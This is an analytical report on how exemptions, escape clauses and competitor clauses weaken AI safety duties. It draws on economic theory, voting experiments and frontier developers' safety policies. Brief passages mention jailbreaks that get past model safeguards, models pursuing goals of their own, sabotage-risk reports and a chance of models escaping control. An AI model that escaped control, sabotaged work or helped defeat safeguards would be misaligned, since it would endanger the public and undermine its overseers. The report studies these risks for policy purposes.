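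If relief is free, the developer will claim it every quarter and the duty disappears. If the fee is above 22, the developer will never use the clause, and the agreement will break as easily as it would without one. With a fee in between, members also don't have to argue about whether an emergency is real, because a developer in no difficulty would rather comply than pay. A competitor clause in a company's own policy usually has no such fee to discourage unnecessary use.

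Escape clauses don't carry over perfectly to AI. A fee that deters a start-up may not deter a company worth a trillion dollars, so it would have to rise with the size of the company or the value of the delay it avoids. Some harms are also irreversible. A government can lower a tariff again after an emergency, but a developer that suspends its safety tests and releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, can't take it back. Escape clauses are better suited to duties such as reporting deadlines, where a member can make up for a lapse.

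### Bargains inside a company

So far this report has treated each developer as a single person with a fixed view of what an exemption is worth. Cyert and March described the firm as a coalition in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Its managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers want different things, and they stay because they receive side payments. Some are money, but many are commitments about policy. A head of research may accept a lower salary at a company that promises to publish its safety work.

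Members of the coalition bargain over the firm's goals and rarely settle them completely. Cyert and March observed that firms live with inconsistent goals, partly by attending to them at different times. A company can write a policy in January that promises thorough testing, then in March promise customers a launch date, and nobody has to reconcile the two until the tests run late.

They also stressed organisational slack, meaning resources beyond the minimum needed to keep everyone in the coalition. In good times, slack lets a firm satisfy its safety staff and its product staff at once. When a rival catches up or money runs short, the slack disappears and the two groups compete for what remains. On this account, a company may weaken a safety duty even if no one has changed their mind about the risk.

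Past bargains also shape new ones inside a firm, because last year's budget or division of work becomes the starting point for this year's. An internal exemption may therefore be as hard to confine as one between companies. A product team that sees another team skip a test will ask for the same treatment.

### Who wins exemptions

Some groups are much better placed than others to ask legislators or officials for exemptions. Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why. Suppose an exemption saves one company $50 million and exposes 100 million people to a risk that costs each of them a dollar. The public loses twice as much as the company gains. But the company will spend several million dollars on lobbying, while no member of the public has reason to spend more than a dollar opposing the exemption, and each would prefer to leave that to others.

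Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) set out the core of capture theory: a well-organised industry can give politicians the votes and money they need in exchange for rules that suit it. One of his examples was the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, while limits were lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed directly with trucks.

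The railways in that example wanted a stricter rule because it restricted their competitors. Stigler's theory therefore doesn't predict that industry will always seek exemptions. A large AI developer might support expensive testing requirements that it can afford but a smaller rival cannot. An exemption for small firms could then protect against capture, even though it appears to weaken the rule.

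The theory also does not easily explain the many safety laws that passed despite industry opposition. The unorganized public does sometimes win, usually after a disaster or when an advocacy group or an ambitious politician takes up its cause. Olson and Stigler explain the details of a law, including most exemptions, more convincingly than they explain whether it passes, because few voters follow the details.

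As a remedy, Buchanan and Congleton's *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998) proposed a constitutional requirement that laws apply to everyone alike. Suppose two industries are equally risky, and one has a legislative majority behind it. If a safety rule binds both, each gets a payoff of 3. If it binds neither, each gets 1. If it binds only the weaker industry, the stronger one gets 5 and the weaker gets nothing. The majority will pick the last option unless it must treat both industries alike, in which case it will choose 3 over 1 and bind both.

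Requiring general rules also prevents the legislature from granting useful exemptions. The four developers could no longer reach 68, because that takes a special rule for one of them. They would get 60, with the fourth developer left outside, but would never fall to 32. Giving up 8 units to rule out a loss of 28 is worthwhile only if imitation is likely. A general rule will also fit some members badly, and legislators can still draft a general-sounding category that only one beneficiary meets, as in the law for cities of between 165,000 and 166,000 people.

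### Whether developers or deployers carry the duty

An AI product usually passes through at least two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and another, a specialist, adapts it for a use such as medical screening. A law that regulates only the specialist in effect exempts the developer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used a formal model to work out what that does to safety. In its simplest version, the game runs as follows:

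1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for each company, which may be zero.
2. The developer and the specialist agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer brings the technology up to some level of safety.
4. The specialist leaves it there or raises it further.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety, and the companies divide the money as agreed.

If either company walks away, both get nothing. In the main numerical example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the companies split the revenue equally and each adds 0.25 units of safety. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes 0.25 in revenue less 0.0625 in costs, for a profit of 0.1875.

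Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the product's existing safety level of 0.50, and requires nothing of the developer. If the revenue split stays equal, the developer can add nothing, because the law obliges the specialist to bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. Safety then falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The developer collects half the revenue, 0.245, for no work. The specialist spends 0.2401 and keeps 0.0049, just enough for it to stay in the deal.

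If the companies can renegotiate the split to maximise their joint profit, safety stays at 0.49, with the developer adding 0.245 and the specialist the rest. The developer takes almost 88% of the revenue and its profit nearly doubles, to 0.37, while the specialist's profit falls to zero.

Safety can fall by more than 0.01. With the split fixed at half each, the model's formulas imply that any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the required level. A requirement of 0.38 would make the product almost a quarter less safe than no requirement would. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak requirement on the specialist will reduce safety whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. The effect also appeared when they let the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

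If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the specialist, each adds 0.5 and safety doubles to 1.0. Each company earns 0.5 and spends 0.25, so its profit is 0.25, up from 0.1875 without any rule.

The companies could not have reached this result by promising each other to do more. Once the developer had brought the product to 0.5, the specialist would make 0.25 by keeping its promise and 0.3125 by breaking it and adding only 0.25. If the specialist broke its promise, the developer would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never agreed. A legal duty on both companies removes this incentive, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. But if the duty is so heavy that a company would lose money, the company will withdraw.

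This effect depends on the market's structure. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to several competing firms, and finds that minimum safety requirements do not backfire. A minimum for the firms either raises safety or changes nothing because they already exceed it. A minimum for the developer leads the firms to do less themselves, but total safety does not fall.

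Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in the earlier model and to its lack of direct competition between specialists. The order of moves probably matters too. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix their shares before anyone invests, so a developer that cuts back on investment keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it earns less if its AI is less safe.

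Tsoy still finds a reason to put a duty on the developer. The developer's safety work benefits every firm that uses its model, but bargaining with each firm separately recovers only part of that benefit, so the developer may invest less in safety than the firms would together be willing to pay for. A moderate duty on the developer can correct some of this underinvestment, though a very strict one might drive it out of the market.

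Both models assume that a safer product earns more or costs less to run. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. When most of the harm would fall on people who never buy the product, neither company has much reason to do more than the law requires, and exempting either one is likely to reduce safety more than these models suggest.

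## Experiments on vote trading and coalition bargaining

Records of real bargains rarely show what each party wanted, so they are a poor test of these theories. In a laboratory, researchers can assign everyone's gains and losses in advance and watch each trade as it happens.

### Trading votes by computer

Casella and Palfrey tested their theory of vote trading on 85 students at Columbia University in 2014. The students were in committees of five, and each started with one vote on each of two or three proposals. Their computer screens showed how many points every member would earn by getting their way on each proposal.

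A student could offer a vote on one proposal in return for a vote on another. If somebody accepted, the student who made the offer saw how the swap would change the results and could still refuse. Trading lasted two or three minutes, plus ten seconds for each completed trade. The computer then cast every vote for the side its holder favoured.

The experiment used three sets of preferences. This is the simplest:

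| Member | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For (49 points) | For (12) |
| 2 | Against (29) | Against (12) |
| 3 | Against (29) | Against (49) |
| 4 | For (12) | For (29) |
| 5 | Against (12) | For (49) |

Without trading, A fails and B passes, each by three votes to two. But member 1 cares more about A, and member 3 cares more about B. If member 1 trades a vote on B for member 3's vote on A, the trade reverses both results and both members gain. Members 2 and 4 can then gain from a second trade, which reverses the results again. No pair can gain from another trade after that, so the theory predicts two trades and the same outcome as without trading.

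The theory also predicts the no-trade outcome for one of the two sets with three proposals. In the other set, only one proposal passes without trading, but the theory predicts a chain of three or four swaps that passes all three and lowers the committee's total by 28 points.

About 96% of the student groups made at least one trade, and the groups averaged between two and three trades a round. The final allocation of votes was stable, meaning no pair could gain from another swap, in 76% of rounds with two proposals and 64% of rounds with three. More than 80% of allocations were at most one trade away from stability. Some of this stability would have occurred by chance, because random swaps often give one side such a large majority that no single vote matters. But the real committees came closer to stability than simulated ones that traded at random.

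Even with trading, the most common outcome for all three sets of preferences was the one that would have occurred without it. This included the set for which the theory predicted a different outcome. Only 17% to 26% of trades gave both traders an immediate gain, and more than 40% changed neither trader's payoff.

The table shows how a trade can leave both outcomes unchanged. Suppose member 5 gives member 2 a vote on A in return for a vote on B. Both members oppose A, so it still fails by three to two. B still passes, but by four to one instead of three to two. Each trader now holds an extra vote on the proposal they care about more, but the trade earns neither of them any points.

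This trade also prevents the one the theory predicted. If members 1 and 3 now make their swap, B still passes, so member 3 concedes on A and gets nothing in return. An early trade that changes no results can therefore preserve the original ones.

Many trades look like the precautionary vote hoarding mentioned earlier, though Casella and Palfrey's statistical estimates suggest that a large share were random. If the students were planning ahead, they rarely succeeded, since fewer than 7% of trades left both traders better off at the end of the round than when they traded.

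Even proof that two legislators swapped support for each other's exemptions doesn't show that either exemption would have failed without the swap.

### Trading face to face

*Vote Trading* (McKelvey and Ordeshook, 1980), the first laboratory study of the practice, reported ninety bargaining experiments with groups of three or five people who could talk to each other. In eighteen of them, participants could make binding trades. In nine of those, their trades first led to an outcome that was worse for everyone than some available alternative, the kind of harm Riker and Brams had warned of.

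Five of the nine groups then moved to a better outcome. According to a later summary by the economists Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy, either everyone agreed to cancel the trades or a majority imposed the result it preferred. The experimenters had set out to test the paradox, so nine in eighteen is not an estimate of how often trading does harm elsewhere. But the experiment shows that people who can see each other and talk freely can still trade themselves into a bad outcome.

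McKelvey and Ordeshook found little sign of the problem when players could not make binding trades. In one three-person game, six of seven trials ended in a roughly fair division.

In a companion paper, *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core*, McKelvey and Ordeshook describe these games in more detail. Each group of five players had a list of bills, usually five, to pass or reject. Any majority could settle a bill permanently by signing a card. In one version, if the first two bills both passed, two players gained 8 points each and the other three lost 4, 4 and 10.

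Each game had a core, which here means a combination of results that no majority would want to replace. The groups reached it in only 19 of 42 trials, and the researchers suspected that players were making deals on a few bills at a time and overlooking the combined result. So in one of the games, they made the players choose among packages covering all five bills. The groups then reached the core in all seven trials.

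This gives limited support to the idea that voting on a whole package can protect a group from its members' side deals. In a different game, groups that also chose among complete options reached the core only about 60% of the time. The core is also not necessarily good for everyone, since one player lost 8 points there in the version described above.

### Returning favours without a contract

Trades without enforcement are closer to most bargains over AI. *Reciprocity and resistance to comprehensive reform* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) tested whether such trades happen.

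In one experiment, 219 participants, mostly students at the University of Konstanz, voted in committees of three. Each committee considered three bills, each of which would give a different member 6 points and take 2 points from each of the others. In the main version, members first voted on all three bills as a package, which would give everyone a net 2 points and needed unanimous support. If anyone vetoed it, the committee voted on the bills one at a time by majority. Members could not communicate, and new committees formed at random in each of the twelve rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

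Purely selfish members would vote down every bill that didn't benefit them. Each bill would then fail if voted on separately, so everyone should accept the package. But a member whose bill comes up first might hope that another member will support it to get a favour in return. If two members pass their own bills and reject the third, each gets 4 points instead of the 2 from the package.

For some committees, the researchers published each member's vote on the separate bills. For others, they announced only whether each bill had passed.

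| | Open ballot | Secret ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Package rejected | 64% | 48% |
| Member whose bill came first vetoed the package | 47% | 25% |
| Members who supported an earlier bill that cost them points | 66% | 37% |
| Members who, after their own bill passed, supported a later one that cost them points | 25% | 18% |

Members offered favours far more often than they returned them. Even so, the member whose bill came first could expect to gain by vetoing the package. Under the open ballot, this member could expect 7.5 points after a veto, compared with 6 from the package (both figures seem to include a starting sum of 4). Participants learned this quickly, and the veto rate among members whose bill came first rose from about 20% in early rounds to about 70% in late ones. The other two members could expect less than 6 points after a veto.

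The difference in package failures between open and secret ballots is only weakly significant, but the difference in vetoes by the first member is much clearer. Fischbacher and Schudy note that unforced trading might be rarer in larger groups or where members don't know each other's preferences, but more common in real legislatures, where members can talk. In a follow-up, *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, they found that such trading continued even when a chair chose the order of the proposals.

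A public record of who supported each exemption helps outsiders detect trades, but it also helps traders check that their partners kept their word. Fischbacher and Schudy don't recommend secrecy as a remedy, and almost half of the packages failed under the secret ballot anyway.

### Agreements that members can refuse to join

Everyone in these voting experiments belonged to the committee, whereas *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) studied groups of ten in which each player could join an agreement or stay out. Every contribution benefited all ten players equally, whether or not they had joined, and each extra unit cost the contributor more than the last.

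One version required members to contribute whatever was best for the members as a group. Theory predicts that only three players will join, each giving three times what they would give alone. A second version halved the duty, which in theory should attract six members. Each would still give three times the solo amount, because the duty rises with the number of members. If a player acting alone gives 1 unit, the total should rise from 16 units to 22, compared with a best possible total of 100.

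Few players joined under the full duty, as predicted, but the lighter duty did not attract more. A group that weakens its terms without gaining members gets less from the members it has. This is evidence against the hope that weaker agreements will at least attract more members.

In a third version, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound them all. More players joined, and the group's total earnings rose substantially. A member can safely propose a high figure under this rule because it takes effect only if everyone else proposes at least as much. But one reluctant member sets the level for the whole agreement.

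Some players still stayed out, which made members less willing to contribute. When the researchers made all ten take part, the same rule often produced nearly the best possible total. The published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), concludes that voluntary coalitions are less effective than compulsory ones.

Another experiment bears more directly on special terms for particular members. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) gave players different costs and benefits. Some groups negotiated a separate commitment for each player, some a common scheme tailored to each player's situation, and some one uniform commitment for all. The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation. According to a later study, *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate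 Negotiations*, somewhat fewer players took part under the uniform commitment than under individual commitments, but those who did contributed almost the amount that was best for the group.

In the earlier example of four developers, exempting one raised the total cut in risk as long as the others didn't imitate it. Schmidt and Ockenfels's result suggests that tailored terms may create another problem, because once every member's terms are negotiable, each may concentrate on reducing its own share. But their experiment compared entire styles of negotiation, so it doesn't show that one narrow exemption from an otherwise uniform duty would do the same damage.

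The order of decisions also matters if members can watch each other decide. The first to opt out leaves the others to bear the cost, so in theory everyone should hurry to refuse. McEvoy (2009), in *Not it*, found that people came closer to doing this when outsiders earned much more than members. An AI agreement would face the same problem if staying out let a developer release its models months earlier.

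### From students to simulated institutions

These experiments show that trades can form without enforcement and often settle when the terms are binding. The percentages should not be applied to AI policy, because Casella and Palfrey's students earned $36 on average, while a developer may have billions of dollars at stake.

In the trading experiments by Casella and Palfrey and by Fischbacher and Schudy, participants also knew exactly what every result was worth to everyone else. Real negotiators hide this information, and lobbyists spend money to change what legislators want. Most importantly for safety, everyone in the experiments who could lose from a trade had a vote. The experiments therefore can't show how far traders would go when most of the harm falls on people without a vote.

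*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict the effects of AI policies. Its simulation used AI agents instead of the students. Each agent played a real institution, such as a chipmaker or a government, with behaviour based on public records such as votes, company filings and lobbying disclosures.

In one part of the study, each agent could propose a joint action to a named partner, stating what it offered and what it needed in return. The researchers counted a proposal as reciprocated if the partner also made a proposal to that agent without having seen the first one. The agents made 74 proposals across 15 laws and other policy measures. Fourteen were reciprocated, which produced seven coalitions.

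Some proposals closely resembled exception trades. In a simulation of the 2022 US controls on chip exports to China, the agent for US chipmakers offered to share data with the government and help it lobby allies in return for faster licences and a safe harbour for chips that met the rules. When acting alone, the government's agent had planned to tighten the controls, but it now committed to adjusting them.

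The agents had nothing to gain or lose, and their agreements bound nobody. Two agents can also propose cooperation to each other without agreeing on terms. In one of the seven coalitions, the agents for Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed working together on a US programme that gives researchers computing power. The real companies had made commitments to the programme, worth $30 million and $20 million. But they were two of six firms that had made separate commitments to the government, and there is no record of a deal between them. Le and colleagues caution that reciprocation is evidence of a shared interest, not of a contract.

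The study is therefore best read as a test of a model's forecasts. Communication between agents was of limited use even for forecasting. Without extra training, a single model that saw all the evidence scored 0.77 out of 1 at predicting who would gain or lose from a policy. Separate agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages. Public records also contain little about private negotiation, where many exemptions are settled.

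The agents' instructions could also change which coalitions formed. In a longer simulation of the chip controls, 13 agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which joined a US actor with a Chinese one. When the researchers required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did so across the US-China divide, and the resulting deals included an exemption for older types of chip.

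## Company safety policies and internal waivers

A frontier developer's safety policy usually lists dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards each one should trigger. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The company that writes such a policy also interprets it and can amend it, so it can exempt itself without asking anyone outside the company, although some of its staff may object.

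The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with 2025 editions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 rows may not match later editions.

| Company and edition | What can loosen a duty | Who decides | Who hears of it |
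|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its duties to delay bind only if it has a clear lead or all relevant rivals are careful | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and a trust if rivals' risks play a major role in the case | The board, the trust and at least 200 staff in full; the public in redacted form |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | The public |
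| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Internal safety and compliance councils | Governments, in some cases where a model poses a serious unmitigated risk |
| Meta, February 2025 | The strictest duties apply only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome | Senior managers | No set duty to notify outsiders |
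| xAI, August 2025 | Trusted parties and government agencies may get fuller access than the public | Staff responsible for each risk | Law enforcement, if serious harm is imminent |

Meta's condition is easy to miss because it is part of a definition. If a rival's model already gives an attacker the same help, Meta's model does not uniquely enable the attack, and on a natural reading the duty never arises. This has much the same effect as a competitor clause, but Meta never has to announce that it is relying on it.

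### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy originally sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The company wrote in 2023 that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

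Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy already let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version replaced this exception with a much broader footnote about competitors. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would also press the US government to act.

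The footnote was easy to miss because the first page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

That version, dated 14 May 2025, also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters). The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

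Anthropic argued that the excluded threats mattered little to the risks that ASL-3 was meant to address. For chemical and biological weapons, it said, the main worry was that many people would get access to an unguarded model, more likely through a widely shared jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument may well be right, but the company changed the standard just before having to meet it, so an outsider cannot tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change. This was an unreciprocated exemption, since nobody visibly gave anything in return.

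Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that its own top standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible".

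Anthropic's new policy separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. ASL-3 protections stayed in the first group. Protection against theft by states moved to the second, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

Under its old safety policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the requirement in version 3.0 of the policy. It had by then chosen to publish a report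 on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what an affirmative case would have, but it was no longer obliged to do the same for its next model.

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since then. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, required the company to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 people, down from all staff with regular clearance. The company may update the policy again to preserve human control over AI-led research, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

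### The three clauses on competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy contains its commitments related to competitors. Two of the three clauses concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its previous pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

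The first clause applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the danger has not changed.

The second clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can. If even one of these competitors can't show this, Anthropic doesn't have to delay to match the rest.

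The third clause covers individual safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could introduce it with no more effort or cost than the rival, it must make a significant effort to catch up. It doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime.

None of these clauses requires a delay in a close race with one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the new approach. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It benefits from this uncertainty because the two delay clauses take effect only on clear or strong evidence. The 2024 footnote instead made the stricter duty the default, and Anthropic needed a reason to relax it.

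If Anthropic decides that AI is imposing a high risk across the industry, and defends its own plans partly by arguing that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals' in its risk report. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust must both approve the report when that argument plays a major role.

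These checks constrain the company somewhat, but they are all internal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the ordinary approval power with the chief executive, is co-founder Sam McCandlish. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust requests it.

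On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold on which these clauses depend, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in a report dated the day before, the company did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company was still "evaluating the implications". Whether it now has a duty to delay depends largely on its own judgment of its rivals.

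### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main argument for these changes is that if one developer paused development to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace for the industry. Anthropic adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

This argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make biological weapons, an attacker can use that one, and Anthropic's pause prevents little. Accident risks add up across companies. If two companies' models each have an independent 2% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is almost 4%, and a pause by one company roughly halves it for as long as the pause lasts. A competitor clause that treats both risks alike therefore excuses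 a company from pausing even when a pause would substantially reduce the risk.

In November 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

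So a company can slow down alone for a few weeks and get useful safety work done, but that is weak evidence about a pause of a year or more, which protection against the most capable states might require. Anthropic's own waiting period is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended, which suggests that competition still limits what the company will do by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to notice in time.

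Critics have focused on Anthropic breaking its earlier commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep them, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes it harder for companies to coordinate later with each other and with governments. Other critics object that if a company can rewrite a commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient, a pause always depended on whether its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea.

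Defenders of the change reply that such policies were meant to evolve and that escape clauses were part of the idea from the beginning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped develop these policies in 2023, suggested that a company could keep scaling if less careful rivals were rushing ahead. But METR wanted such a company to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. This would have placed a real burden on the company, similar to the fee that makes an escape clause credible in a trade agreement. Version 3.4 requires a published risk report and the board's approval, but no direct warning to a government.

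Anthropic's promise had been conditional all along, and broadly so since 2024, so the 2026 rewrite did not replace an unconditional promise with a conditional one. The critics are right, however, about how the company presented it. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. The rewrite also changed the default, from strong safeguards that the company could relax to weaker ones that it might strengthen.

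Williams and Freund were negative about Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy at first but became more positive. They consider three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the competitor clause, or drop it openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third, partly because invoking the clause would tempt the company to understate how much risk its own models add. Anthropic had also found that burdensome duties gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold.

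That second point has some support, since Anthropic has now declared that it met its research threshold. But such a declaration is easier to make when it has fewer consequences. Anthropic also had a fourth option, which was to promise a short pause at each major threshold, say two months, whatever its rivals did. Its six-week delay suggests that it could have managed something close to this.

The looser policy has had some successes. It introduced a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that performs at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Non-binding goals can evidently lead to safety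 work when they are achievable and don't require the company to hold back a product.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contained a tighter clause than Anthropic's 2024 footnote. OpenAI could reduce the safeguards it required for a type of capability only if a rival had released a system that reached "High" or "Critical", the framework's two danger levels, for that capability. OpenAI also had to rigorously confirm what the rival had done before reducing them.

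OpenAI also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition stops OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but it doesn't stop a gradual decline if several companies adopt the same clause. Suppose two companies have safeguards that score 80, and a third releases a model with safeguards that score 40. The first company could drop to 60 and the second, which now has two weaker rivals to point to, could drop to 50, and both would still comply with their own policies.

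The judgment about overall risk could prevent this, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself. OpenAI's 2025 clause also required an actual release, whereas Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a rival was only about to reach a dangerous capability. OpenAI rewrote its safety rules in 2026 and may have changed or removed the clause.

Each company's competitor clause works more like an exemption granted in advance to whichever company acts second. It is not an exception trade, because the rival agrees to nothing and may not know that its conduct has relaxed another company's duty.

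### Duties relaxed inside companies

Some safety commitments lapse without any change to their wording. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team never received that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded it.

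The computing power went to other work, so other teams gained from the broken promise. There is no evidence that the safety team accepted the loss in exchange for anything, and Leike's resignation suggests that it did not. Cyert and March's account of the firm fits better: the company made a generous commitment when doing so required little sacrifice, and did not keep it once product teams wanted the same chips.

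Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, citing former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Microsoft first denied the report, then confirmed that the tests had used the model.

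Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, recounts that Altman told the company's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one.

Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and computing power, which gave it influence, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI excused the Indian test in return for either. It isn't clear that anyone granted a waiver. If Microsoft went ahead without one, the test breached the procedure and shouldn't be described as an exemption.

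A more recent case at Anthropic comes closer to an exchange. In June 2026 the company began storing all traffic on certain models for 30 days to help detect misuse and complex cyberattacks. After business customers objected, Anthropic worked with them on a replacement that lets businesses control how their data is stored and reviewed, and run automated safety monitoring without human review by Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

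Customers escaped a duty they disliked, and they now take part in the monitoring. Anthropic presumably kept business it might have lost. But the report does not mention any customer who threatened to leave or promised to stay, so any exchange is an inference. How much the change reduced safety depends on whether the customers' monitoring catches what Anthropic would have caught using its stored records.

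Anthropic and OpenAI also fell short of their commitment to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz describes the commitment as only partly delivered and attributes the shortfall to the companies' desire to protect their intellectual property, an explanation that does not involve a bargain.

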